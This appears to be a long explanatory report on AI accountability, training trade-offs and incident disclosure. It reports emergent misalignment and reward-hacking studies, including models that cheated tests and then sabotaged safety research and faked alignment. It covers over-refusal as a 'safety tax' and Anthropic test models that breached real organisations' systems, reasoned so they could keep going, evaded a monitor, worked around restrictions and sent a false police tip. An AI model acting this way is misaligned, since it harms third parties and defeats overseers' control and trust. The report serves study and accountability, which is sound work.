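Weak records can also make safety claims impossible to verify. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 refunds, but the log has enough detail to judge only 600, of which 6 broke a safety rule. The shop might report a 1% violation rate, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6%, if none of the other 400 broke the rule, to 40.6%, if all of them did. The shop can't assume that the other 400 resemble the rest, because a crash that disrupts a refund may also destroy its record.

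Neither Nian and colleagues nor Ezell and colleagues measured whether companies with better records have fewer repeated failures. The main support for this link comes from the reasoning above and from industries such as aviation, where investigators use detailed reports of accidents and near-misses to find causes and recommend changes.

### Privacy, cost and power

A full log of a refund agent's work contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, so keeping it creates another way for private information to leak. Nian and colleagues say companies can record selectively, redact and encrypt, but admit they haven't established which of these methods would leave enough detail for an audit.

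Bindschaedler and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their system encrypts each event with a different key, so a shop can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand. But it derives all the keys in a batch from one batch key, and anyone who obtains that key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch. The shop can later destroy the batch key, which makes the contents unreadable but leaves the hash chain intact. It is uncertain whether this counts as deletion under European privacy law.

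Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a limited period and extending that period when an incident needs investigation or the agent does riskier work, such as making purchases. This seems a reasonable compromise, although with a short default period the complete logs could be gone before some customers complain.

The objection about cost is weaker if it concerns computing. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system takes about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 millionths of a second and 272 bytes for a plain log. Paying people to read the logs and investigate complaints would probably cost a shop far more than the computing.

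The most serious objection is that records achieve nothing unless someone has the power to act on them. Ezell and colleagues accept much of this, noting that outsiders can't hold a developer to account using reports it keeps private, and that regulators who see the evidence may lack the expertise to analyse it. Moffatt's screenshot led to a payment because the tribunal could issue an order that a court would enforce.

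New laws give some of this power to officials, but not always to the people harmed. The attorney general can sue a developer under the RAISE Act, but private individuals can't. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the EU's AI Office fine companies, inspect their premises and order them to preserve data. These powers mainly cover AI products whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. If a shop bought its refund agent from a company that built it on another company's model, the shop would usually answer to a national authority instead.

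## How changing one property of a model changes others

A shop that wants its refund agent to catch more fraud can add a separate check, which leaves the model unchanged, or train the model itself. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its response to every input. Because developers don't reserve separate weights for fraud detection, courtesy and privacy, training for one property usually changes others.

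Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, software calculates a gradient, which lists how much the model's errors would grow if each weight rose slightly, and then moves the weights the opposite way. If *a* is the gradient for errors on one property and *b* the gradient for errors on another, a step of size *s* that targets only the first changes errors on the second by roughly

−*s*(*a* · *b*)

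The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A positive sum means both properties improve, and a negative one means the second gets worse.

Suppose a model has two weights, and its gradient is (3, 1) for missed fraud and (−1, 2) for honest claims wrongly refused. The dot product of the two gradients is −3 + 2 = −1. With a step size of 0.1, a training step to reduce missed fraud lowers errors on fraud by 0.1 × (9 + 1) = 1 and raises errors on honest claims by 0.1. That increase is small, but it can add up over many training steps.

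Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found signs of this overlap in real models. They fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a small set of examples, and compared the models' internal activity before and after. The activity changed in moderately to highly similar ways on training prompts and unrelated test prompts.

### Scores from 121 models

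In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) evaluated 121 language models on 46 tests, in more than 5,000 runs. They group the tests into nine "services", each scored from 0 to 100. Four cover making things up, writing secure code, declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three cover how models handle misleading changes of wording, unfamiliar styles of writing, and users who try to get round the model's rules. The last two cover privacy and fairness, and none of the nine measures uptime or accountability.

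Several names on their leaderboard refer to smaller versions of well-known models. "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5, and "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. The team last tested these in November and December 2025, along with older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The open models include newer families, such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, but the results don't cover proprietary models released in 2026.

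Models that were better at resisting misuse tended to be worse at answering harmless requests (correlation −0.39, 95% confidence interval −0.54 to −0.20). Differences in one score account for about 15% of the variation in the other. Deniz and colleagues call this trade-off a "safety tax". It comes from over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests because its safety behaviour is too broad.

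Privacy had little connection with most other scores. Its correlations with the other eight averaged 0.13, ignoring sign, and six of them were not statistically significant. The team concludes that ordinary safety training doesn't address privacy. But privacy's correlation with declining harmful requests was 0.38, almost exactly as strong as the safety tax, while the other seven correlations averaged about 0.09.

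### Why these correlations don't show a cause

Two properties can be correlated across models even if neither affects the other. A cautious developer might train its models to resist misuse and separately train them to avoid medical topics. The models would score well on resisting misuse and badly on answering harmless requests, but the misuse training wouldn't have caused the bad score.

Models from the same family also aren't independent evidence. Five Qwen3.5 models of different sizes all score between 98.6 and 99.5 for resisting misuse and between 78.4 and 79.6 for answering harmless requests. They are close to a single data point, so counting them as five probably makes the confidence interval too narrow. The team also left providers' content filters on, so some scores may reflect the filters rather than the model's weights.

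Comparing successive models from one developer removes some of these differences. These are the scores for four developers:

| Older and newer model | Resisting misuse | Answering harmless requests | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku → Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.5 → 98.5 | 67.2 → 82.3 | 80.8 → 78.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 Flash | 49.7 → 70.3 | 90.4 → 94.4 | 58.9 → 65.1 |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 mini | 51.4 → 90.2 | 94.4 → 87.9 | 91.1 → 69.4 |
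| Grok 3 mini → Grok 4 Fast | 47.4 → 73.2 | 94.4 → 88.3 | 67.4 → 68.4 |

OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google all made their models more resistant to misuse. OpenAI's and xAI's models became somewhat less helpful on harmless requests, but Anthropic's and Google's became more helpful. The loss of helpfulness that can come with safer models, known as the safety tax, is therefore common, but developers can sometimes avoid it.

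GPT-5 mini scored 21.7 points lower than GPT-4o on privacy, the largest fall in the table. Almost all of the drop came from one of the four privacy tests, which checks whether a model reveals e-mail addresses from a well-known collection of old company messages. The score on that test fell from 96 to 10, while the average of the other three barely moved, from 89.4 to 89.1. GPT-5 mini was still very good at refusing to disclose bank details and home addresses. The comparison is also between a full-size model and a small one, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI's newer training affected privacy in general.

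### Comparing a model with a changed version of itself

Changing one model and testing it again gives better evidence of cause. Deniz and colleagues did this for distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The score for coping with misleading wording fell from 56.9 to 2.6, and the score for unfamiliar styles from 79.4 to 10.0. The score for harmless requests hardly changed (90.3 to 89.2). A different distillation method, IDA, reduced the same model's robustness only moderately.

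The team blames the lack of a training stage in which student models normally also learn from the teacher model's corrections to their own answers. DeepSeek's models did not go through this stage because the student and teacher divide text into different units. According to the team, the student then learns to copy the teacher's exact words with too much confidence, and a small change in a question can change its answer.

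This may not explain the whole fall. The wording tests ask a model to choose between two or three labels, so random guessing would score about 33 to 50. The distilled Llama model scored 2.6, which suggests that it often gave no recognisable answer, perhaps because its long reasoning reached the limit on response length. Another model distilled from R1, based on Qwen3 8B, scored 65.6. Distillation evidently changed the Llama model's behaviour in these tests, but the reason is still uncertain.

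Compression can also improve some properties and damage others. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, compressed models by replacing each large grid of weights with two smaller ones that approximate it. Compressed versions of Llama 2 13B revealed less memorised training data, but in two of three settings they revealed more personal details from earlier in the conversation. They were often less affected by misleading wording, but their accuracy on everyday ethical questions fell by as much as 40%. For a shop whose agent handles customers' addresses, leaks from conversations would matter more than the improvement in training-data privacy.

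### A privacy method that costs some groups accuracy

In some cases, the mathematics of training shows how one property of a model damages another. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, reviews five properties: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the ability to express uncertainty. The review considers how each property affects each of the others and gives examples of harm. It deliberately concentrates on harmful interactions, so it can't show how common they are compared with helpful ones.

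Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing any one person's data barely changes the likely results of training. The usual method calculates a separate gradient for each person's data and limits each person's influence by shrinking any gradient above a fixed size, which is called clipping. It then averages the gradients and adds random noise.

Clipping also affects some groups more than others. A model makes larger errors on people who are rare in its training data, so the gradients from their examples are larger and clipping shrinks them more. Suppose a shop trains its agent on 90 ordinary claims and 10 from customers with foreign bank accounts. The agent already handles the ordinary claims well, so each pulls a certain weight down with a force of 0.1, while each foreign-account claim pulls it up with a force of 2.

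| | Ordinary claims (down) | Foreign claims (up) | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without clipping | 90 × 0.1 = 9 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 11 up |
| Clipped at 0.5 | 90 × 0.1 = 9 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 4 down |

Clipping has reversed the direction of the step, so the agent now gets worse at foreign claims. Customers with foreign accounts would find the agent unreliable, even if its average accuracy hardly changed. Cresswell cites experiments in which this method widened the gap in accuracy between groups, and later work that identified uneven clipping as the main cause.

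Removing those customers' data would only make another group the most exposed to privacy attacks. Fairness methods can also reduce privacy, since checking whether an agent treats ethnic groups equally usually requires the shop to collect data on ethnicity.

In another of Cresswell's examples, which concerns accountability, a shop might adjust an agent's decisions after the model has made them, so that groups get similar results. An explanation of the model's reasoning would then no longer match the decision the customer received, which would make an appeal harder to judge.

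### Narrow training that produces broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour can produce other kinds that never appeared in the training data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not disclose them to the user. Some of the model's answers to questions unrelated to code then recommended violence or argued for wiping out humanity.

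The rate depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was about 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% is the fairer estimate because those questions were not chosen for their answers.

Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026). Flawed code alone therefore doesn't produce the effect, and what the examples imply about the programmer's intentions seems to matter. One explanation is that a model can learn "behave badly" more easily than "behave badly only when writing code". *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes another, in which a model stores many concepts in overlapping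 patterns of activity, so strengthening one concept also strengthens those that overlap with it.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect in models that learned to cheat. Its researchers rewarded models for passing automatic tests of their code, and some tests had loopholes. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes how models that learned to exploit the loopholes also sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. When Anthropic's researchers told a model during training that exploiting loopholes was acceptable, it still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned.

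Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. They averaged ten measures of misbehaviour into one score, where higher is worse. The five runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had been told cheating was acceptable scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

They also tried to prevent the effect by first training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as harmless. The model then spoke approvingly of cheating, even when challenged, but these stated attitudes did not reliably predict how later training would change it. After it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents.

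Other replications have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got open models to cheat consistently but found broader misbehaviour only some of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models twice each. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became broadly misaligned both times.

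The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping early, while keeping at least 90% of the skill they were training. But all 12 models trained to give reckless medical advice became misaligned on the benchmark, and stopping early never prevented this without losing more than 10% of the skill. Medical advice is closer than code to the benchmark's questions about harm, so the benchmark may partly have measured the trained behaviour itself.

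In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training data. They calculated the shift in each kind of misbehaviour by dividing the increase in its rate by the largest increase possible. If a model's rate of deception rose from 20% to 36%, for example, the shift would be 0.16/0.80 = 0.2.

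The average shift in misbehaviour ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. The two newest models changed least, although the fine-tuning method may have modified too little of Qwen3.8 to affect it much. Ministral's share of coherent answers also fell by 23 percentage points, so fine-tuning made it both less safe and less reliable.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its average shift, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The two results may be compatible, because the largest model in the first study had 70 billion weights and the consistent effects in the second appeared only above 200 billion.

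When a change to a model worsens two properties, restoring one may not fully restore the other. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and cut its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty raised that score to 79.4%, but 24.2% of answers were still misaligned. A remedy can also seem more complete than it is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes three remedies that made misbehaviour rarer, but it still reappeared in response to particular kinds of prompt.

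### Combining properties into one score

An overall misalignment score can hide changes in particular kinds of misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on the eight questions from the original insecure-code study and found 1,317 pairs with identical rates of misalignment. In 68% of these pairs, fine-tuning had shifted the two models by amounts that differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0% misalignment on the eight questions, even though separate tests showed that they discriminated more than before the training.

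Overall scores also depend on how much weight each property gets. Deniz and colleagues ranked their 15 best models under six weighting profiles for uses such as healthcare, coding and customer service. On average, 27% of model pairs switched order between two profiles, compared with about half for two unrelated rankings. GPT-4o came first for research and 14th for coding, while GPT-5 mini never fell below third. These 15 models have similar averages, from 75.0 to 81.8, so modest changes in the weighting can reorder them. The rankings were more stable when all the models were included.

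Changing the weighting doesn't stop a high score on one property from offsetting a very low one on another, which is why Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their reliability average. Suppose a shop is choosing between three refund agents:

| Agent | Safety | Reliability | Accountability | Average | At least 70 on each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 95 | 49 | 80 | No |
| B | 79 | 78 | 77 | 78 | Yes |
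| C | 72 | 90 | 75 | 79 | Yes |

Agent A has the highest average, but its records are too poor to settle many complaints. If the shop counts safety twice, A's average rises to 84, and B overtakes C by 78.25 to 77.25. If the shop requires a score of at least 70 on every property, it has to reject A whether or not it counts safety twice.

Averaging makes sense when a strength in one property can compensate for a weakness in another. Quick replies might make up for clumsy wording, but they don't help a customer whose complaint nobody can investigate. The shop could therefore set minimums for essential properties and use an average to choose among the agents that meet them.

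The minimums are partly arbitrary, and measurement error matters when a score is close to the minimum. If an agent passes 71% of 400 test claims, its true pass rate could easily be anywhere from about 67% to 75%, so the shop can't be confident that the agent meets a minimum of 70%.

Whether a model meets a minimum score can also depend on a single questionable test. Of the 20 highest-ranked models in *aiXamine*, only Gemma 4 26B, in fifth place, scores at least 70 on all nine services. Gemma 4 31B, which ties for third, falls 0.4 points short on privacy. Without the test about old e-mail addresses, its privacy score would be 89.

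## How technical failures became failures of accountability

An AI product can get worse even when its model's weights stay the same. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to the software around its models that lowered the quality of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Users complained for weeks before the company fully explained what had happened, and by then many were also complaining about the company's honesty.

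### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code's models write out their reasoning before they act, and an "effort" setting controls how much they write. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because the models sometimes took so long on high that the program seemed to have frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April, after users said they would rather wait for better work.

Claude Code normally keeps a model's earlier reasoning so that the reasons for each edit remain available to it. To save time and money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour, Anthropic made a change on 26 March that was meant to delete the older reasoning once, when they came back. A bug made the software delete it again on every later turn. As the model lost more of its earlier reasoning, it repeated itself and made odd choices. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing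 earlier work, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the models to write at most 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, at most 100 in a final answer. Anthropic wanted to make a new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. The limits made the code worse, and it withdrew them on 20 April.

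This account comes from *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem Anthropic published on 23 April to explain what went wrong and why. The company also reset every subscriber's usage limits that day.

Internal tests missed the three problems for different reasons. They showed that medium effort produced slightly worse work, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test all missed the deletion bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's own staff, many of whom used a different version of Claude Code from customers. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

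The word limits passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one test only after they ran a broader set of tests, removing the instructions line by line. Drops this small are hard to detect. If a tool completes 70% of test tasks under its old instructions and 67% under new ones, its developer would have to try each version on roughly 3,800 tasks to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Somewhat fewer would be enough if both versions attempted the same tasks.

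The timing made complaints hard to interpret. From 26 March to 7 April, a user whose tool seemed careless might have been affected by the lower effort setting, the deletion bug, both or neither. On 13 April, none of the three changes affected users who had installed the latest version. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from those it usually received.

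### What users concluded

In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It then said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit and had announced them in its public list of updates. Some users said Anthropic had "gaslit" them. Muratcan Koylan, who works at Sully.ai, complained that people defending Claude Code had made users question the quality of their own work.

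A company's denial of a failure does more damage when the failure is silent. A programmer who gets bad code has to work out whether the tool has got worse or she has asked for the wrong thing. If the company tells her the tool is fine, she may waste days looking for her own mistake.

Some users could check for themselves, because Claude Code keeps records on their computers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without researching it first and that its reasoning was shallower. The postmortem doesn't confirm everything she reported, but her findings fit the causes Anthropic identified. Her files gave customers some evidence of their own, as Moffatt's screenshot of Air Canada's chatbot had.

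Other evidence for the decline was weaker. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Differences of one or two points hardly show a decline. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. His team's measure combined defects, security problems and completed tasks, whereas Anthropic's 3% covers only the effect of the word limits on one test.

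Many critics inferred that Anthropic had lowered quality because it was short of computing power. They had some circumstantial evidence. Anthropic had suffered outages and restricted use at peak hours, and it told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. The lower effort setting also reduced how much text its models produced. However, the deletion bug made the servers repeat work, so it would have been a poor way to save computing power. The postmortem shows that speed and users' costs influenced two of the changes, but not that a shortage of computing power did.

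Anthropic also said it never intentionally degrades its models. This is consistent with the rest of its account if "models" means the weights, which did not change. But users were paying for Claude Code as a whole, and Anthropic had knowingly accepted slightly worse work from it in exchange for speed. This difference in meaning caused part of the dispute over Anthropic's honesty.

Reactions to the postmortem varied. Some commenters credited Anthropic for publishing it, and Kennedy was glad the company was addressing the problem but called the month-long wait "crummy". Another user appreciated the explanation but doubted that everything was fixed. InfoQ reports that one user found the word limits still in place after Anthropic had supposedly removed them, and got better work from the tool by using a program that countered them. InfoQ treats the improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis,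 but the program addressed five problems at once, so the improvement doesn't show which of them mattered.

When Anthropic apologised in June for restrictions that users couldn't see in its model Claude Fable 5, Fortune (2026) recalled the Claude Code complaints as an earlier case in which users had accused the company of lacking transparency.

### The postmortem of September 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem seven months earlier. On 5 August 2025, it began sending some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations, where its model Sonnet 4 gave worse answers. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests between servers made the problem more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server,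 and some had many, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server.

Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word. Engineers had unknowingly been hiding this bug since December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem. They removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

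Anthropic admitted in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that its tests had not captured what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic also restricts when engineers can read customers' conversations, so they couldn't easily examine the bad answers. Protecting customers' privacy therefore made it harder to explain the failure to them.

The software developer Willison (2025) was "really glad" to see so much detail in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, though he thought the company's reputation for reliability had taken a "notable hit". His reaction is one blog post, so it can't be compared directly with the anger of many users in 2026. Still, the time Anthropic took to publish doesn't seem to explain why the later postmortem met so much more suspicion, because it published 43 days after the first bug appeared in 2025 and 50 days after the first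 change in 2026.

Anthropic's actions in the meantime seem more important. All three problems in 2025 were accidents, and Anthropic described them that way. The lower effort setting in 2026 was a deliberate choice, which the company defended before reversing. By then, users also knew that Anthropic had dealt with the same kind of complaint in 2025. It had promised that year to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems customers use. Those tests might not have caught the 2026 problems, which were in Claude Code rather than the servers, but Anthropic's testing again did not reproduce what customers were experiencing.

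### Cruise: what the car did

Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, and General Motors owned about 80% of the company. Cruise had a much clearer record of its failure, and its staff understood the main facts within hours.

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

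A safety feature caused the car to move the second time. Cruise had programmed its cars to reach a minimal risk condition after a minor collision by looking for a safer place to stop. Engineers found that this car had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. If it had identified a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. It could have travelled up to 100 feet, but it stopped early because it detected a difference in its wheels' speeds and wrongly attributed this to a broken sensor.

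### What regulators heard

The best account of the next day comes from a review that Cruise paid the law firm Quinn Emanuel to conduct. Luu, who writes about software engineering, published detailed notes on the review. At 3:45 am, a Cruise engineer posted a message saying the car had moved again after the collision. At 6 am, more than 100 employees attended a meeting where staff discussed the dragging. By then, Cruise had issued a press statement that blamed the human driver and didn't mention the dragging. At 6:45 am, Cruise's leaders decided not to correct the statement.

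Cruise held four meetings with officials that day. It planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging and let the video "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, with the mayor's office, the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise told the officials what they might have missed. In the fourth, with the city's police, fire and transport departments, the video played properly, and an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it.

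California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage Cruise showed at their 3 October meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. The DMV received the complete video on 13 October. Many Cruise employees believed that they had played the whole video at the meeting, and the law firm concluded that they had probably tried to.

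The omission in Cruise's written reports is easier to establish. NHTSA requires crash reports to describe what happened after the crash as well as during it. Cruise left the dragging out of the report it filed on the afternoon of 3 October and out of an update about ten days after the accident. The paralegal who prepared the update had checked for news, but no one had told them to add the dragging. Cruise did not include it until a report on 2 November, after General Motors had urged Cruise to be more thorough.

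### Did Cruise mean to mislead anyone?

Quinn Emanuel examined about 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff, but no regulators. Although it criticised Cruise's leaders harshly, it found that the evidence "does not establish" that employees had set out to mislead regulators. *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reported that officials at Cruise did not intentionally deceive regulators, which is a stronger claim than a lack of proof that they did.

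Ten months later, Cruise accepted a criminal charge. According to the San Francisco US Attorney's Office press release *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, introduce a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if Cruise kept to the agreement for three years.

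These two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the law firm assessed everything Cruise's staff had told several regulators, while the charge concerned a written record for one of them. Both sources also have limitations, since Cruise paid for the review and had a strong incentive to admit the offence, which let it avoid a trial.

The surviving messages give mixed evidence about whether Cruise meant to conceal the dragging. Cruise uploaded the full video to NHTSA about an hour before filing the report that left out the dragging, which would make little sense if it meant to hide it. But while preparing for the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer had described the car's second movement as something Cruise would need to explain. Someone later marked the prepared answer "not discussed". After the DMV meeting, one employee wrote that Cruise was "kind of lucky they didn't ask".

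Cruise most likely had no overall plan to hide the dragging, but some of its staff seem to have realised that regulators had missed it and chosen not to point it out. Either way, the regulators had to judge whether the cars were safe without knowing the most important fact about the crash.

### From a bad report to no service

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars commercially, saying that the car's behaviour showed Cruise's vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. By omitting information, Cruise had made it harder for officials to judge the cars' safety.

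The order applied only in California and still allowed testing with a human driver, but Cruise soon withdrew its whole US fleet, including cars with drivers (Mathews, 2024). The chief executive resigned, General Motors replaced most of the other managers, and Cruise cut nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 jobs. Cruise paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. It later returned some cars to the road with human drivers, but its driverless taxi service never came back, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

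Cruise's safety failure had led to a failure of disclosure, and within a month passengers had no service. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", but it's hard to say how much of the loss came from the disclosure failure alone, since the DMV's safety finding might have been enough for a suspension. Cruise had also been in trouble before the crash, when a bug in June 2023 stopped about a dozen of its cars at one junction and blocked traffic for hours. When General Motors ended the service, it blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding.

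On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a solution, and its leaders refused. If Cruise had paused its service and told the DMV about the dragging that morning, officials would probably still have investigated, but they might have focused on the dangerous fault rather than on the company's honesty. They would also have had much less reason to doubt what Cruise told them about the repair.

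### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic had to report failures that its customers and regulators didn't know about. It tests how well its models can break into computer systems, and an outside company, Irregular, had built some of these tests. The tests were supposed to run in sealed environments with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left some environments connected. Anthropic's instructions still stated that the models had no internet access and were in a simulation.

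In four incidents, the earliest in January 2026, models trying to complete a test gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The open connection was a dormant fault until a model used it.

Most of Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the resulting failures. The company had removed the cyber safeguards that it puts on public models so that it could measure everything the models could do. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had watched some high-risk tests as they ran but generally only checked a sample of the records afterwards.

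Anthropic found the problem because of another company's disclosure. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's response. On 23 July, Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs and halted its cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents the next day, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything.

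### An explanation that didn't last

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. It argued that the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise. It based this mainly on the models' written reasoning.

Anthropic withdrew that explanation on 9 September. Its researchers had restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real did little to change what the model did, and it stopped only when that evidence was unmistakable. The researchers concluded that the model had acted recklessly and had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company conceded that it should not have relied on what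 its models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

A model's written reasoning may mislead investigators who rely on it. A later test found that an automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A log of only the model's actions would have revealed less about its reasons, but it couldn't have misled the monitor in this way.

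The environments' configuration and the models' behaviour both contributed to the harm. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. But an open connection doesn't force a model to attack anyone, and another model stopped once it identified its target as real. That may have been luck, since it continued in most of the researchers' reruns. Similarly, if a shop connected its refund agent to the wrong customer database, correcting the connection would end the immediate danger, but the shop should also find out why the agent carried on when the names didn't match.

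Anthropic's first search missed some records, which contained the fourth incident. Staff found these records in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that was preparing to investigate. The company then searched about 481 million records, using a first scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other incident of similar or greater severity. It also gave METR access to employees and records from outside the period of the incidents.

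Some observers wondered about Anthropic's motives. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta joked that the company was boasting about three incidents. Anthropic could benefit from advertising how capable its models are, and nothing it published can rule out that motive. But its September account is a poor advertisement, because in it Anthropic admitted to worse behaviour by its models and to a mistaken explanation in July.

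### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, three days before OpenAI's announcement, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form, suggesting that it might have information about a killing.

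The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police replied that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information.

The July review covered cybersecurity tests, so it would probably not have included this task. Anthropic disclosed the tip, along with several other kinds of unintended behaviour, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact", notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal tests, according to Southern's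 *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

The harm in Philadelphia was small partly because the website's spam filter worked. Without it, a detective might have spent time on a worthless lead, or a family might have been given false hope. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its report, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names it is harder for outsiders to check the claim that the impact was minimal.

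### Where the delays came from

The dates show that the companies were slow at different things.

| Failure | First occurrence | When the company knew | When it informed those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
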